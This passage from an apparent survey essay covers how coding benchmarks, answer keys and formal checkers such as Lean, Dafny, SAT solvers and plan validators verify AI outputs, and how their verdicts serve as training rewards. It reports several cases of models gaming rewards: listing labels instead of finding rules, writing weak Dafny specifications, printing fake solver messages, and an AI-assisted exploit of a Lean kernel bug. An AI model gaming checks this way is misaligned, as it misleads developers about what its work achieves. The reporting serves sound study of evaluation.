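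OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model had struggled with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other tasks are sound, 82 of the 500, or 16%, are flawed. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, had estimated an error rate of 5–10% on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed" there.

The audit also gave OpenAI a reason to distrust some successes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter that the task description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A model that has seen the original fix in training can pass an unfair test that a capable programmer would fail.

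Tests can also let wrong programs through. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 patches by 30 leading systems that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. They wrote stronger tests, partly by having a language model produce plausible but faulty versions of the known repair and adding tests to catch the ones that passed. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.78%). The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. The earlier *UTBoost* (2025) found 26 tasks in the benchmark with weak tests and rejected 15.7% of the patches that had passed on those tasks. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that faulty additional changes accounted for 36.4% of the patches it classed as certainly incorrect.

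In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a task asked programmers to pass a database password to another program in a new way that works only if the password is text. The original tests used only a text password, and 25 patches that passed them would fail if the password were a number. Yu and colleagues consider these patches wrong. However, the task description, as they summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, so OpenAI's auditors might have objected to the new test for checking something the task never asked for. Deciding whether the old test is too loose or the new one too strict requires a judgement about what the task requires, which can't be made from the tests alone.

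In February 2026, OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but it withdrew the recommendation in July. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Reviewers assisted by AI agents counted 200 broken tasks, and panels of five engineers counted 249. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports that a separate audit of the full set found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's figure may be higher partly because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were too weak.

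### Right answers for the wrong reasons

RLVR with an answer key rewards a solution if its final answer is correct, even when an earlier step is faulty, as in many of the ProcessBench solutions. GRPO assigns the same advantage, A, to every step in a solution, so when the final answer matches the key, it makes the faulty step more likely too.

Training can encourage a model to skip the reasoning. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark that asks for a general rule explaining a set of labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the output gave each example the right label. Models trained with RLVR learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding the rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The researchers then built a checker that closed this loophole, and with it the reward stayed close to the models' true performance.

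Answer keys can have the same weakness. Among the mathematics items in Humanity's Last Exam that failed the first check, 59.6% had a valid answer, but 65.9% had an invalid explanation. The two shares total 125.5%, so at least a quarter of the items had a right answer with a faulty explanation. A faulty explanation doesn't affect a model's score, which depends only on the final answer, but it matters to a developer who wants to use the explanations as examples of good reasoning.

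Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, try to check the reasoning without a fully formal proof. Their system rewrites a solution as a series of small changes and requires each one to be justified by a citation, a calculation or a fact from the problem. Language models then judge whether the justification covers the whole change. The system caught 94.7% of 95 proofs with planted errors, compared with 83.2% when models judged each proof as a whole. Nearly all of the advantage came from catching unstated assumptions and invented citations, and there was none on arithmetic errors.

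Saldivar and Slivinski needed a reliable answer key to measure how often the system approves wrong answers, so they used 185 of the questions that Zhai and colleagues had verified. The system approved 105 solutions, and 91.4% of them were right. Its approvals are still opinions, but they are about smaller questions than whether an entire proof works.

### One mistake in the key or thousands in the labels

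An answer key still relies on human judgement, but people exercise it before the model writes anything. Suppose a developer has 10,000 problems and the model writes 16 solutions to each. Annotators who judged all 160,000 solutions with a 5% error rate would make 8,000 mistakes, scattered throughout the data. An answer key with 2% of its entries wrong would contain 200 mistakes, which could affect up to 3,200 verdicts, all on the same 200 problems.

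These rates are only illustrative, and a key as bad as BIRD's would be far less accurate than the annotators. The bigger difference is how much work it takes to fix the mistakes. Correcting the 200 entries corrects every verdict that depends on them, including those in later training runs. Someone has to find the annotators' 8,000 mistakes one by one, and the next run produces new solutions for people to judge.

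The disadvantage of an answer key is that its errors don't cancel out. A wrong entry penalises the right answer every time the model gives it, so sampling more solutions doesn't help. The error is therefore a bias, even if the person who wrote the entry made a random slip. Annotators who judged the same solutions separately might disagree, which would alert the developer to a problem.

Models' answers can provide a similar warning. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed every multiple-choice exam question on which at most one model's answer matched the key. It found two wrong entries in the key, both in the same high-school exam, and corrected them before scoring any model. This check takes little effort, but it can't catch a wrong entry that most of the models agree with.

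Reviewers who judge each output separately can notice faults that nobody anticipated when writing the answer key. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some rejections were about code quality, but others were because the patch failed to fix the problem or broke other code.

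METR needed the adjustment because the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. They didn't know who had written each patch. Reviewers can therefore find faults that tests miss, but two reviewers may well disagree about the same patch, whereas a test suite applies the same requirements to everyone.

Repairing references can be cheap once someone has located the faults. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated procedure that closed loopholes in 9 of 11 programming tasks for $3.60. In another study, repairing the 18 worst test suites in a dataset removed about half of the wrongly rewarded programs. Finding the faults is harder. Three experts had reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release, yet OpenAI found many of the remaining faults only by examining the tasks that a strong model kept failing.

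## What a formal specification is and what a machine check guarantees

A formal specification covers every possible input, while even a repaired test suite covers only the inputs someone put into it. Anyone writing a specification for the database password task would have to decide whether a password can be a number, because the specification has to give the password's type.

A checker is sound if it accepts only outputs that meet the specification, and complete if it accepts every output that meets it. A checker that rejected every output would be sound but useless. The answer-matching programs that Huang and colleagues tested were close to sound, because they rarely accepted wrong answers, but far from complete, because they often rejected right ones.

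### A plan checked step by step

A planning problem consists of initial facts, a set of possible actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen, and effects, which are the facts it adds or removes. Researchers usually write planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file contains the general rules for actions, and another contains the objects, initial facts and goal of a particular task.

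Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, give the standard definition of a correct plan. If s_t is the set of facts that hold after t actions, and a_t is the next action, then

s_{t+1} = γ(s_t, a_t)

Here γ applies the action's effects if its preconditions hold in s_t. A plan of n actions is correct if each action's preconditions hold when it is applied and the goal holds in s_n.

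Suppose a robot hand can hold one block at a time. Block A is on block B, blocks B and C are on the table, and the goal is to have B on C. One plan is to pick up B and put it on C. To pick up a block, the hand must be empty and the block must be clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. A validator checks these preconditions against the initial facts, rejects the plan at step 1, and reports that the precondition "B is clear" failed.

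The corrected plan moves A out of the way first:

| Step | Action | Preconditions | Situation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift A off B | A is on B, A is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds A; B and C are clear |
| 2 | Put A on the table | The hand holds A | All three blocks are on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table, B is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds B; A and C are clear |
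| 4 | Put B on C | The hand holds B, C is clear | B is on C; the hand is empty |

Every precondition holds and the last situation includes the goal, so the validator accepts the plan. If step 2 had put A on C instead of on the table, steps 2 and 3 would still have been possible, but step 4 would have failed because C would no longer be clear. A person skimming the plan could miss that error, but the validator would catch it because it tracks every fact.

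*VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes a plan validator that planning researchers still use. Plans that look reasonable often fail this sort of check. Jiang and colleagues had six language models write plans for delivery problems directly, and the models' success rates ranged from 22% to 57%. Newer models have since replaced all six.

### A sorting specification with a loophole

Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list of whole numbers, and specifies that the output must be in ascending order, meaning that no number is larger than the one after it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers to be out of order. A sound checker can accept this program, and the fault is in the specification.

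The developer can repair the specification by also requiring that each number appear as often in the output as in the input. If the added condition required only that the same numbers appear in both lists, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and lose one of the 3s. Together, the two conditions leave exactly one correct output for every input.

Tests can't establish that a program meets this specification. There are about 2 × 10^96 different lists of ten 32-bit numbers, and the program should also work on longer lists. A proof can cover every list because it is based on how the program works. Insertion sort, for example, starts with an empty list and adds the input's numbers one at a time, placing each just before the first larger number, or at the end if there is none. The empty list is in order. If the list is in order before an insertion, it is still in order afterwards, because everything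 before the new number is no larger and everything after it is larger. Each insertion adds one number and removes none. Both conditions therefore hold however long the input is.

One advantage of tests over such a proof is that they run the compiled program on a real machine, whereas the proof is about the source code, before a compiler translates it into machine instructions.

### Kinds of checker

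Checkers differ in what they take in, and in how much they return besides a yes or a no:

| Checker | Input | Result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan validator | A plan, rules for actions and a goal | Acceptance, or the step and precondition that failed | The rules may misdescribe the world |
| SAT solver | A formula made of true-or-false variables | Values that make the formula true, or a report that none exist, often with a proof | Some large formulas take too long |
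| SMT solver | A formula that can also involve numbers and other data | The same, or "unknown" | No algorithm can decide some kinds of formula in every case |
| Model checker | A system's possible states and moves, and a property | Confirmation, or a sequence of moves that violates the property | The number of states grows very quickly |
| Program verifier, such as Dafny | Code with conditions written alongside it | Confirmation, or the condition it couldn't prove | Programmers often have to supply extra hints |
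| Proof assistant, such as Lean | A statement and a formal proof | Acceptance, or the place where the proof fails | Somebody has to find the proof |

A SAT (satisfiability) solver can also search for plans. A program creates a variable for each fact and each action at each step. It then builds a formula that is true only if the variables describe a valid plan of a chosen length. In the blocks example, the formula for three steps has no solution, and the solution for four steps is the plan in the table above.

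When a solver finds a plan, a validator can check it, but when a solver reports that no plan exists, the user has nothing comparable to check unless the solver also produces a proof. In *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, Abdulaziz and Kurz (2020) describe a program that encodes planning problems as logical formulas, which they proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Using it to test a state-of-the-art SAT-based planner, they found that the planner sometimes reported that no plan of a certain length existed when one did.

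SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers also handle arithmetic and other kinds of data. One could have caught the mistaken factoring of x³ − x² − x + 1 described earlier. If a user asks for a value of x at which the polynomial differs from (x − 1)(x + 1)², the solver can return x = 0 as a counterexample. If the user asks for an x of at least −1 at which the polynomial is negative, the solver can report that none exists, which proves the original claim.

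In Dafny, programmers write the conditions that should hold before and after each piece of code. They also give each loop an invariant, a condition that stays true on every pass. For insertion sort, part of the invariant is that the list built so far is in order. Dafny turns the code and conditions into formulas and passes them to an SMT solver. If the solver can't prove a formula, the program may still be correct but lack a strong enough invariant.

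Proof assistants can express almost any mathematical statement, but until recently people had to write most of the proofs themselves. The mathematician Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and led the project to formalise his proof. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the project took about 20 years of human work for some 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had produced in 11 days.

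### What limits a checker

Some classes of questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every question in the class. One example is whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which Yuri Matiyasevich proved undecidable in 1970. An algorithm can always decide whether a solution exists if the unknowns can be any real numbers. Proof assistants avoid the problem of undecidability by leaving the search for a proof to the user or another program. Checking the steps of a finished proof is mechanical, even if no algorithm could have been sure of finding it.

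A check can also require too much computation to give an answer. A system with 30 on-off switches has about a billion possible states, and every extra switch doubles the number. Model checkers have ways to avoid listing the states one by one, but these don't always help. A planner that runs out of time hasn't shown that no plan exists.

The result also depends on how well the formal description matches the world. Jiang and colleagues describe a delivery problem in which a model listed the package, the truck and both locations correctly but left out the connection between two places. The file was well formed, but the truck couldn't move, so the planner found no solution. Such mistakes were common. Before any extra training, the software could read 76.3% of the files that the small model Llama 3.1-8B wrote, and the planner found a plan for only 9.7% of those readable files, although every problem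 had a solution.

An omission like this at least produces a visible failure. If the file had included a road that doesn't exist, the planner could have returned a plan that used it, and a validator would have accepted the plan. Physical systems can be much harder to describe. To prove that a self-driving car keeps a safe distance from pedestrians, engineers need a model of how pedestrians move, and nobody has a satisfactory definition of which camera images contain a pedestrian.

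### What has to be trusted when Lean accepts a proof

Lean's users don't normally write out every logical step. They use programs called tactics, which may search at length to fill in the details. A tactic has to produce a complete proof in a simpler core language, and a comparatively small program, the kernel, then checks that proof. Tactics can therefore contain mistakes without making a false theorem pass. *Trust*, a guide to what Lean's users depend on, points out that a tactic can be as complex as its author likes without adding to the code that users have to trust. The same is true of a language model that writes a proof.

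Users still have to trust the logic that the kernel implements, and Hales's case for Lean's reliability starts there. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves. One response was to restrict which sets mathematicians can form, which led to modern set theory. The other was type theory, which Lean uses. In type theory, an expression like Russell's breaks the rules of grammar.

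Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner to reassure mathematicians who are used to set theory. Werner showed how to translate standard set theory into the kind of type theory that Lean uses, and how to translate a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore produce one in the extended set theory. This is strong support for the type theory's consistency, because mathematicians have used set theory for a century without finding a contradiction. It isn't absolute proof, since Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Werner's result also covers only the logic, and the kernel's code could still contain programming mistakes.

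A user can also weaken the logic by declaring an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms*, Lean provides three axioms known to be consistent, but a false axiom would undermine every proof that uses it. The rules of logic allow any statement to be proved from a contradiction. Lean tracks the axioms each theorem depends on, and a user can print the list. The list also shows unfinished work, because Lean treats `sorry`, which authors write in place of a missing proof, as an axiom.

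How much more checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from possibly malicious attempts to trick the software, and it puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the latter group. For honest work, Lean's own tick marks and the list of axioms are usually enough. For high-risk cases, the guide recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, isolated so that it can't tamper with anything else, and exports the result. It then rechecks the exported proof with the kernel and checks that the proof establishes the trusted statement.

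The user still has to trust the logic, the kernel, comparator and the sandbox, and that the trusted statement expresses what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, takes a similar view. It treats AI-written Lean code as important evidence for a theorem, but only after some tests. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, but none of the three that it withdrew over a sign error did.

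### False proofs that passed the kernel

In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a proof of something false. The proof concerned the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found an exception. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published the proof, a "disproof" of the conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. It had no gaps marked `sorry`.

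Lean's creator, de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel skipped a check on part of a certain kind of complex definition. Three days after Kumar's publication, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour. De Moura stresses that the bug was a programming mistake and not a flaw in Lean's logic. An ordinary proof was unlikely to trigger it by accident, because the part of Lean that reads users' definitions would have rejected the faulty definition. To exploit the bug, a program had to send that definition straight to the kernel. The release note for the fix, *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), adds that the exploit worked even against comparator.

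Users who want more assurance can run a proof through a second, independently written kernel. The main one for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but a week-old version of it also accepted the Collatz disproof because the disproof exploited both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda, which its developers had just fixed. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

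De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, because a false proof needed two separate mistakes to get through, but that users must keep both programs up to date. Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, is less impressed by independent checking. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

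Such cases appeared within weeks. A researcher at OpenAI used AI to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of those in the first batch. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes three later false proofs. Nanoda rejected two, which relied on the same kernel fault, but accepted the third. These proofs came from people searching for faults, so they don't show how often a second kernel catches errors in ordinary mathematics.

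As with human judges, a second checker helps most when its mistakes are independent of the first's. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents another kernel, written in Lean itself so that researchers can prove things about it. Its developer had copied the official kernel's treatment of the definitions involved in the Collatz case, so it had the same bug. De Moura says the planned proof of Lean4Lean's correctness, unfinished at the time, would have exposed the bug.

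Paulson mainly objects that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle and similar systems start from a few basic principles, and their developers construct recursive functions and complex data types from those principles, outside the kernel. This is laborious, but a mistake in the construction can't introduce a contradiction. Lean's kernel handles complex data types directly, and the Collatz bug was in that code. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends the proof assistants HOL Light and HOL4 to anyone who cares most about soundness.

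Lean's developers have since tried to prove their kernels correct. In October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean comes with four additional kernels and a single command that re-checks a project with all of them. One, called con-leche, has a proof that it can't accept a contradiction if the set theory behind the proof is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The official kernel checked the proof, so this assurance is partly circular, but a mistake would now have to go undetected in more than one place. Con-leche checks the 2.5 million lines of Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds, which is fast enough for routine use.

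De Moura writes that the current method for re-checking proofs with external kernels doesn't scale to the biggest developments, such as the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem or another project of more than 50 million. These are also the proofs that people are least able to read for themselves.

Other checkers have had similar faults. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) showed that existing plan validators had bugs, and wrote one that they proved correct in Isabelle/HOL. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* reports a bug, since fixed, in cvc5, a leading SMT solver used to verify cryptographic programs.

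Most users will never encounter these bugs by accident. Their rarity is less reassuring when a developer uses a checker's verdict as a training reward, because training is a search for outputs that the checker accepts.

### A verified program and the code beneath it

A proof about a program depends on less software than the running program does. The kernel can check the proof without running the program. Someone who runs the program also relies on the compiler, the operating system, the hardware, and the runtime, which is supporting code that handles tasks such as allocating memory.

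An experiment tested what this means in practice using lean-zip, a file compression program that ten AI agents wrote in Lean and proved correct. One of its main theorems guarantees that, for every input smaller than a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. On its own, this specification has a loophole like the one in the sorting example. A program that left the data unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything.

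*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a researcher had a Claude agent look for faults in lean-zip in April 2026. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether any make it misbehave. The researcher first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't find out the code was verified and give up. The agent ran the program more than 105 million times in about 19 hours.

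The agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, where a miscalculated size could make a program write beyond the memory set aside for it. The fault affected every version of Lean up to then. The agent also found that a malformed archive could crash lean-zip by making it request far too much memory. That problem was in the code that reads archive files, for which nobody had proved any theorems.

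The theorems may be only partly responsible for the impressive absence of faults in the verified code, because fuzzing mostly detects crashes and memory errors, and Lean's type system prevents many of those in any Lean program. The experiment is better evidence about where faults remain, since both faults it found were in code that the proofs didn't cover.

Faults in supporting code can also affect how proofs are displayed. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof of a few lines beside the tick marks that normally mean Lean has accepted a theorem. The security company traced the problem to low-level code for handling text, not the kernel's logic, and Lean's developers have fixed it.

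## Training models on the results of formal checks

A developer can turn a checker's verdict into a reward, as with an answer key, by giving 1 to an output that the checker accepts and 0 to one it rejects. Many checkers also report where an output fails. The plan validator, for example, reported that the precondition "B is clear" didn't hold. Researchers have used such reports to reward the parts of an output separately, to rank outputs, and to label data for training other models.

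### From error report to reward

In 2024, Jha and colleagues described a general method called reinforcement learning via symbolic feedback (RLSF). Each round of training has four steps:

1. The language model answers a prompt in a formal language, for example by writing a program.
2. A symbolic tool, such as a compiler or an algebra system, analyses the answer and returns a certificate, which is a report that locates any errors.
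3. A reward function converts the certificate into a list of numbers, one for each token in the answer.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes tokens with high rewards more likely.

In RLHF, the reward model usually gives the whole answer one score. If a 15-line program fails because of one bad line, the low score counts against the other 14 lines too. Process reward models score each step, but they learn to do this from labels.

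When a model translates pseudo-code into C++ and the program doesn't compile, every token in the lines that the compiler identifies as faulty gets a reward of 0, and every other token gets 1. If the program does compile, every token gets 1 plus the share of tests that the program passes, so each token in a program that passes 6 of 10 tests gets 1.6.

The researchers first trained each model on example translations, which is called supervised training, and then added one of two kinds of reward. For Google's CodeGemma 2B, the results were:

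| Training | Programs that compiled | Programs that passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 11.3% | 9.0% |
| With a yes-or-no reward | 54.9% | 12.8% |
| With a reward for each token | 64.0% | 28.8% |

GPT-3.5, a much larger model that the researchers didn't train, passed every test 21.0% of the time. All these models are now long out of date.

The comparison doesn't show how much the token-level detail helped, because the two rewards were also based on different checks. The yes-or-no reward depended only on whether the program compiled, while the token rewards also took account of the tests. This difference matters because a model can learn to write programs that compile without getting better at writing correct ones. Training another model, Stable Code 3B, with the yes-or-no reward raised the share of its programs that compiled from 12% to 48%, but the share that passed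 every test fell from 10.0% to 9.2%.

The Game of 24 gives a cleaner comparison. The player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 4, 6 and 8, one solution is (4 + 8) × (6 − 4). An algebra program checked the models' equations. Llama 2 7B solved 1% of the test games both before training and after training with a yes-or-no reward, but 26% after training with token rewards. Gemma 2B solved 2% before training, 1% after training with the yes-or-no reward and 17% after training with token rewards.

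Jha and colleagues used some tools that could check only part of what they wanted. In one chemistry task, a model had to predict the product of a reaction. The tool penalised impossible molecules and any atoms that weren't in the starting materials, but a molecule can pass both checks and still be the wrong product. After training, 99.8% of answers from Galactica, a small model, were valid molecules, but only 19.8% matched the reference product. The second figure may understate its accuracy, because the researchers chose inputs with more than one possible answer.

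### Traffic rules in place of preferences

A checker can also compare two outputs in place of an annotator. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to write driving instructions and ranked the instructions by how many traffic rules they satisfied.

The model writes several sets of steps for a task such as turning right at a traffic light. It then rewrites them in a fixed vocabulary of observations, such as "car from left", and four actions: stop, turn left, turn right and go straight. A program converts the steps into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. A second automaton, based on human expertise or manuals, describes how the lights, cars and pedestrians at the junction can change.

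A model checker then examines every sequence of events that the two automata allow together and tests each of 15 rules. The rules are written in temporal logic, which can express requirements about time, such as "whenever there is a pedestrian, the car eventually stops". In each pair of instruction sets, the one that satisfies more rules is preferred. The researchers used about 3,000 such pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model. The share of rules that the instructions satisfied rose from 60% to over 90%.

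The appendix to *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023) includes an example of a left turn at a junction with a separate left-turn light. Before training, the model's instructions were to wait for that light to turn green, wait for oncoming traffic to clear, and then turn. After training, its instructions were to stop if the light isn't green and to turn left if it is.

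The old instructions broke one rule, which allows a left turn without a green left-turn light only if no car is coming from the left, the right or the opposite direction. The probable reason is a fault that the model checker found in the old right-turn instructions. The driver checks the light once and then waits for something else. The light can turn red and a car can approach during that wait, but the instructions don't include a second check. Yang and colleagues argue that a person reading the instructions would be unlikely to notice this.

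The new instructions satisfy all 15 rules without mentioning oncoming traffic because the rules forbid turning across an oncoming car only when the left-turn light isn't green. Another rule forbids turning left whenever a car is coming from the left, whatever the light. The new instructions would break that rule if a car came from the left while the light was green, so they can pass only if the automaton for the junction leaves that situation out. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a driver from the left who runs a red light. Yang and colleagues state more generally that the formal guarantee holds only if the model of the environment includes every change that can really happen.

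Many people would probably prefer the old instructions because they sound more careful. Whether that would be a mistake depends on which danger is greater, the light changing or an oncoming driver ignoring it. Counting rules doesn't show which is greater, because every rule has the same weight. The researchers didn't ask anyone to compare the instructions, so the study doesn't show which ones annotators would have chosen.

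### When every attempt fails

GRPO learns only from differences between the attempts in a group, so a model trained on yes-or-no rewards learns nothing from a problem it never solves. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will fail all eight attempts in a group about 92% of the time (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92). PPO calculates its updates differently but has the same limitation, because identical rewards provide no basis for favouring one attempt over another. This probably explains why Llama 2 learned nothing about the Game of 24 from yes-or-no rewards.

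Ranking instructions by the number of rules they satisfy avoids the problem, since a set that meets 12 rules ranks above one that meets 9 even though neither is perfect. For proofs, *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) based rewards on where a proof first fails. A Lean proof is a series of tactics, and Lean reports which of them fail. If Lean accepts the whole proof, every tactic gets a reward of 1. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05, and the failing tactic and all later ones get −0.1.

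The method subtracts the group's success rate from these rewards and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage. It does this only at the first token of each tactic, which usually names the tactic and so determines what the proof does next. For a group of eight attempts, the totals at those tokens are:

| Position of the tactic | All eight attempts fail | Two of eight succeed |
|---|---|---|
| In an accepted proof | (none) | 1.73 + 0.75 = 2.48 |
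| Before the first error | 0 − 0.05 = −0.05 | −0.58 − 0.30 = −0.88 |
| At or after the first error | 0 − 0.10 = −0.10 | −0.58 − 0.35 = −0.93 |

In both cases, a valid tactic in a failed proof scores 0.05 higher than an invalid one. This difference hardly matters when some attempts succeed, because the gap between success and failure is far larger, but it is the only information the model gets when every attempt fails.

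Lean can confirm that a tactic is valid, but a valid tactic may bring the proof no closer to its goal, so training on tactic rewards alone did little. Before the extra training, a model called STP-Lean solved 56.7% of the problems in MiniF2F, a benchmark of formalised competition problems. A problem counted as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded. The model solved 56.8% after training on tactic rewards alone, about 57.9% with the yes-or-no reward alone, and 59.2% with both.

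MiniF2F's test set has 244 problems, so adding the tactic rewards helped the model solve about three more problems than the yes-or-no reward alone. On ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, the model solved about 19% before training, after training with the yes-or-no reward, and after training with both. A second model improved by less than a percentage point on each benchmark.

A failed check in this kind of training also doesn't always mean that the proof is wrong. Kim and Yun gave Lean 15 seconds to check each attempt and treated anything slower as a failure. A 5-second limit gave the worst results, because even fairly simple proofs often took longer, but limits of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes worked better than 30. They suggest that rejecting slow proofs taught the model to write shorter ones, which are less likely to contain mistakes.

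### When the model writes the formal description

In the studies above, people or existing datasets supplied the requirement. Some training methods instead have the model write the formal description that the checker uses, so the model can earn a reward by describing an easier task.

In *Re:Form* (2025), the Veri-Code Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory trained models to add specifications to Dafny programs, including preconditions on the input and postconditions on the output. At first, the researchers rewarded any specification that had correct syntax and that Dafny could prove true of the program. The models learned to leave out whatever was hard to prove. For insertion sort, a model could write only that the output is as long as the input, which is true but doesn't require the output to be sorted.

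The researchers therefore added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. Dafny checks two conditions:

- The new precondition allows every input that the reference precondition allows.
- For those inputs, the new postcondition implies the reference postcondition.

"The output is as long as the input" doesn't imply that the output is in ascending order, so the weak specification for insertion sort gets no extra reward. With the original reward alone, the share of specifications that met this standard kept falling during training. The added reward stopped the decline, though Dafny could verify slightly fewer specifications.

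The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, had supervised training on 3,000 examples and was then trained with rewards on another 4,500. The researchers tested it on 300 harder programs that chained several functions. Dafny verified its first attempt on 14.0% of them, compared with 8.3% after supervised training alone. For Claude, which produced the reference specifications, the figure was 2.7%.

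Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote *Re:Form*'s reference specifications to fit existing code. If a sorting program wrongly dropped repeated numbers, an accurate specification would include that behaviour, and Dafny would accept it. The reward therefore measures how well a model describes what a program does, which may differ from what its programmer intended.

In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) trained models to translate logic puzzles into formulas for a solver. Each puzzle asks whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses slightly more than 1, so guessing loses a little on average. The model earns another 1 if its formula is logically equivalent to the correct one, plus small rewards for a readable answer and a solver call that runs.

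A right answer can come from a wrong formula. Suppose the question is whether a factory can pack exactly 50 widgets using boxes of 4 and boxes of 6. The correct formula requires 4x + 6y = 50, with x and y both whole numbers of at least 0. If the model omits the condition that x and y can't be negative, the solver still returns "yes", which is correct. But the faulty formula also allows x = 14 and y = −1, which the correct formula rules out. A solver that searches for values allowed by only one of the two formulas will find this difference.

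The equivalence reward made a clear difference for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model:

| Training | Right answers | Equivalent formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.2% | 94.0% |
| Without the equivalence reward | 91.2% | 80.6% |
| Without the supervised stage | 54.9% | 48.1% |

Without the equivalence reward, roughly one response in ten must have reached the right answer without a correct formula. Some responses earned the reward for a working solver call just by loading the solver and printing a message saying so. The last row shows how hard it is to learn from rewards when successes are rare. Before any training, the model gave a readable answer less than 20% of the time, and the supervised stage gave it enough early successes to learn from.

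Sun and Meel could check equivalence because a program had generated each puzzle from a known formula. A developer who has only an English description of the task has no such formula to compare with.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) worked under that restriction in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*. Their model reads a planning task in English and writes both PDDL files, and a planner then looks for a plan. The model can make a plan easier to find by changing the goal. In the blocks example, if it replaced "B is on C" with "B is on the table", the goal would already be true at the start, so a plan with no steps would solve the task as written in the files.

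Their method uses one model in three roles. The Actor writes the PDDL files, the Judge predicts whether the planner will succeed with them, and the Editor uses the planner's error messages to repair files that fail. The Actor's reward combines the planner's result with the Judge's score, and the Editor's reward falls with each extra repair. But the Judge learns only from whether the planner succeeded, so it has no independent information about what the English text meant. The researchers' bound on the Judge's error includes how often the planner succeeds with incorrect files or fails with correct ones.

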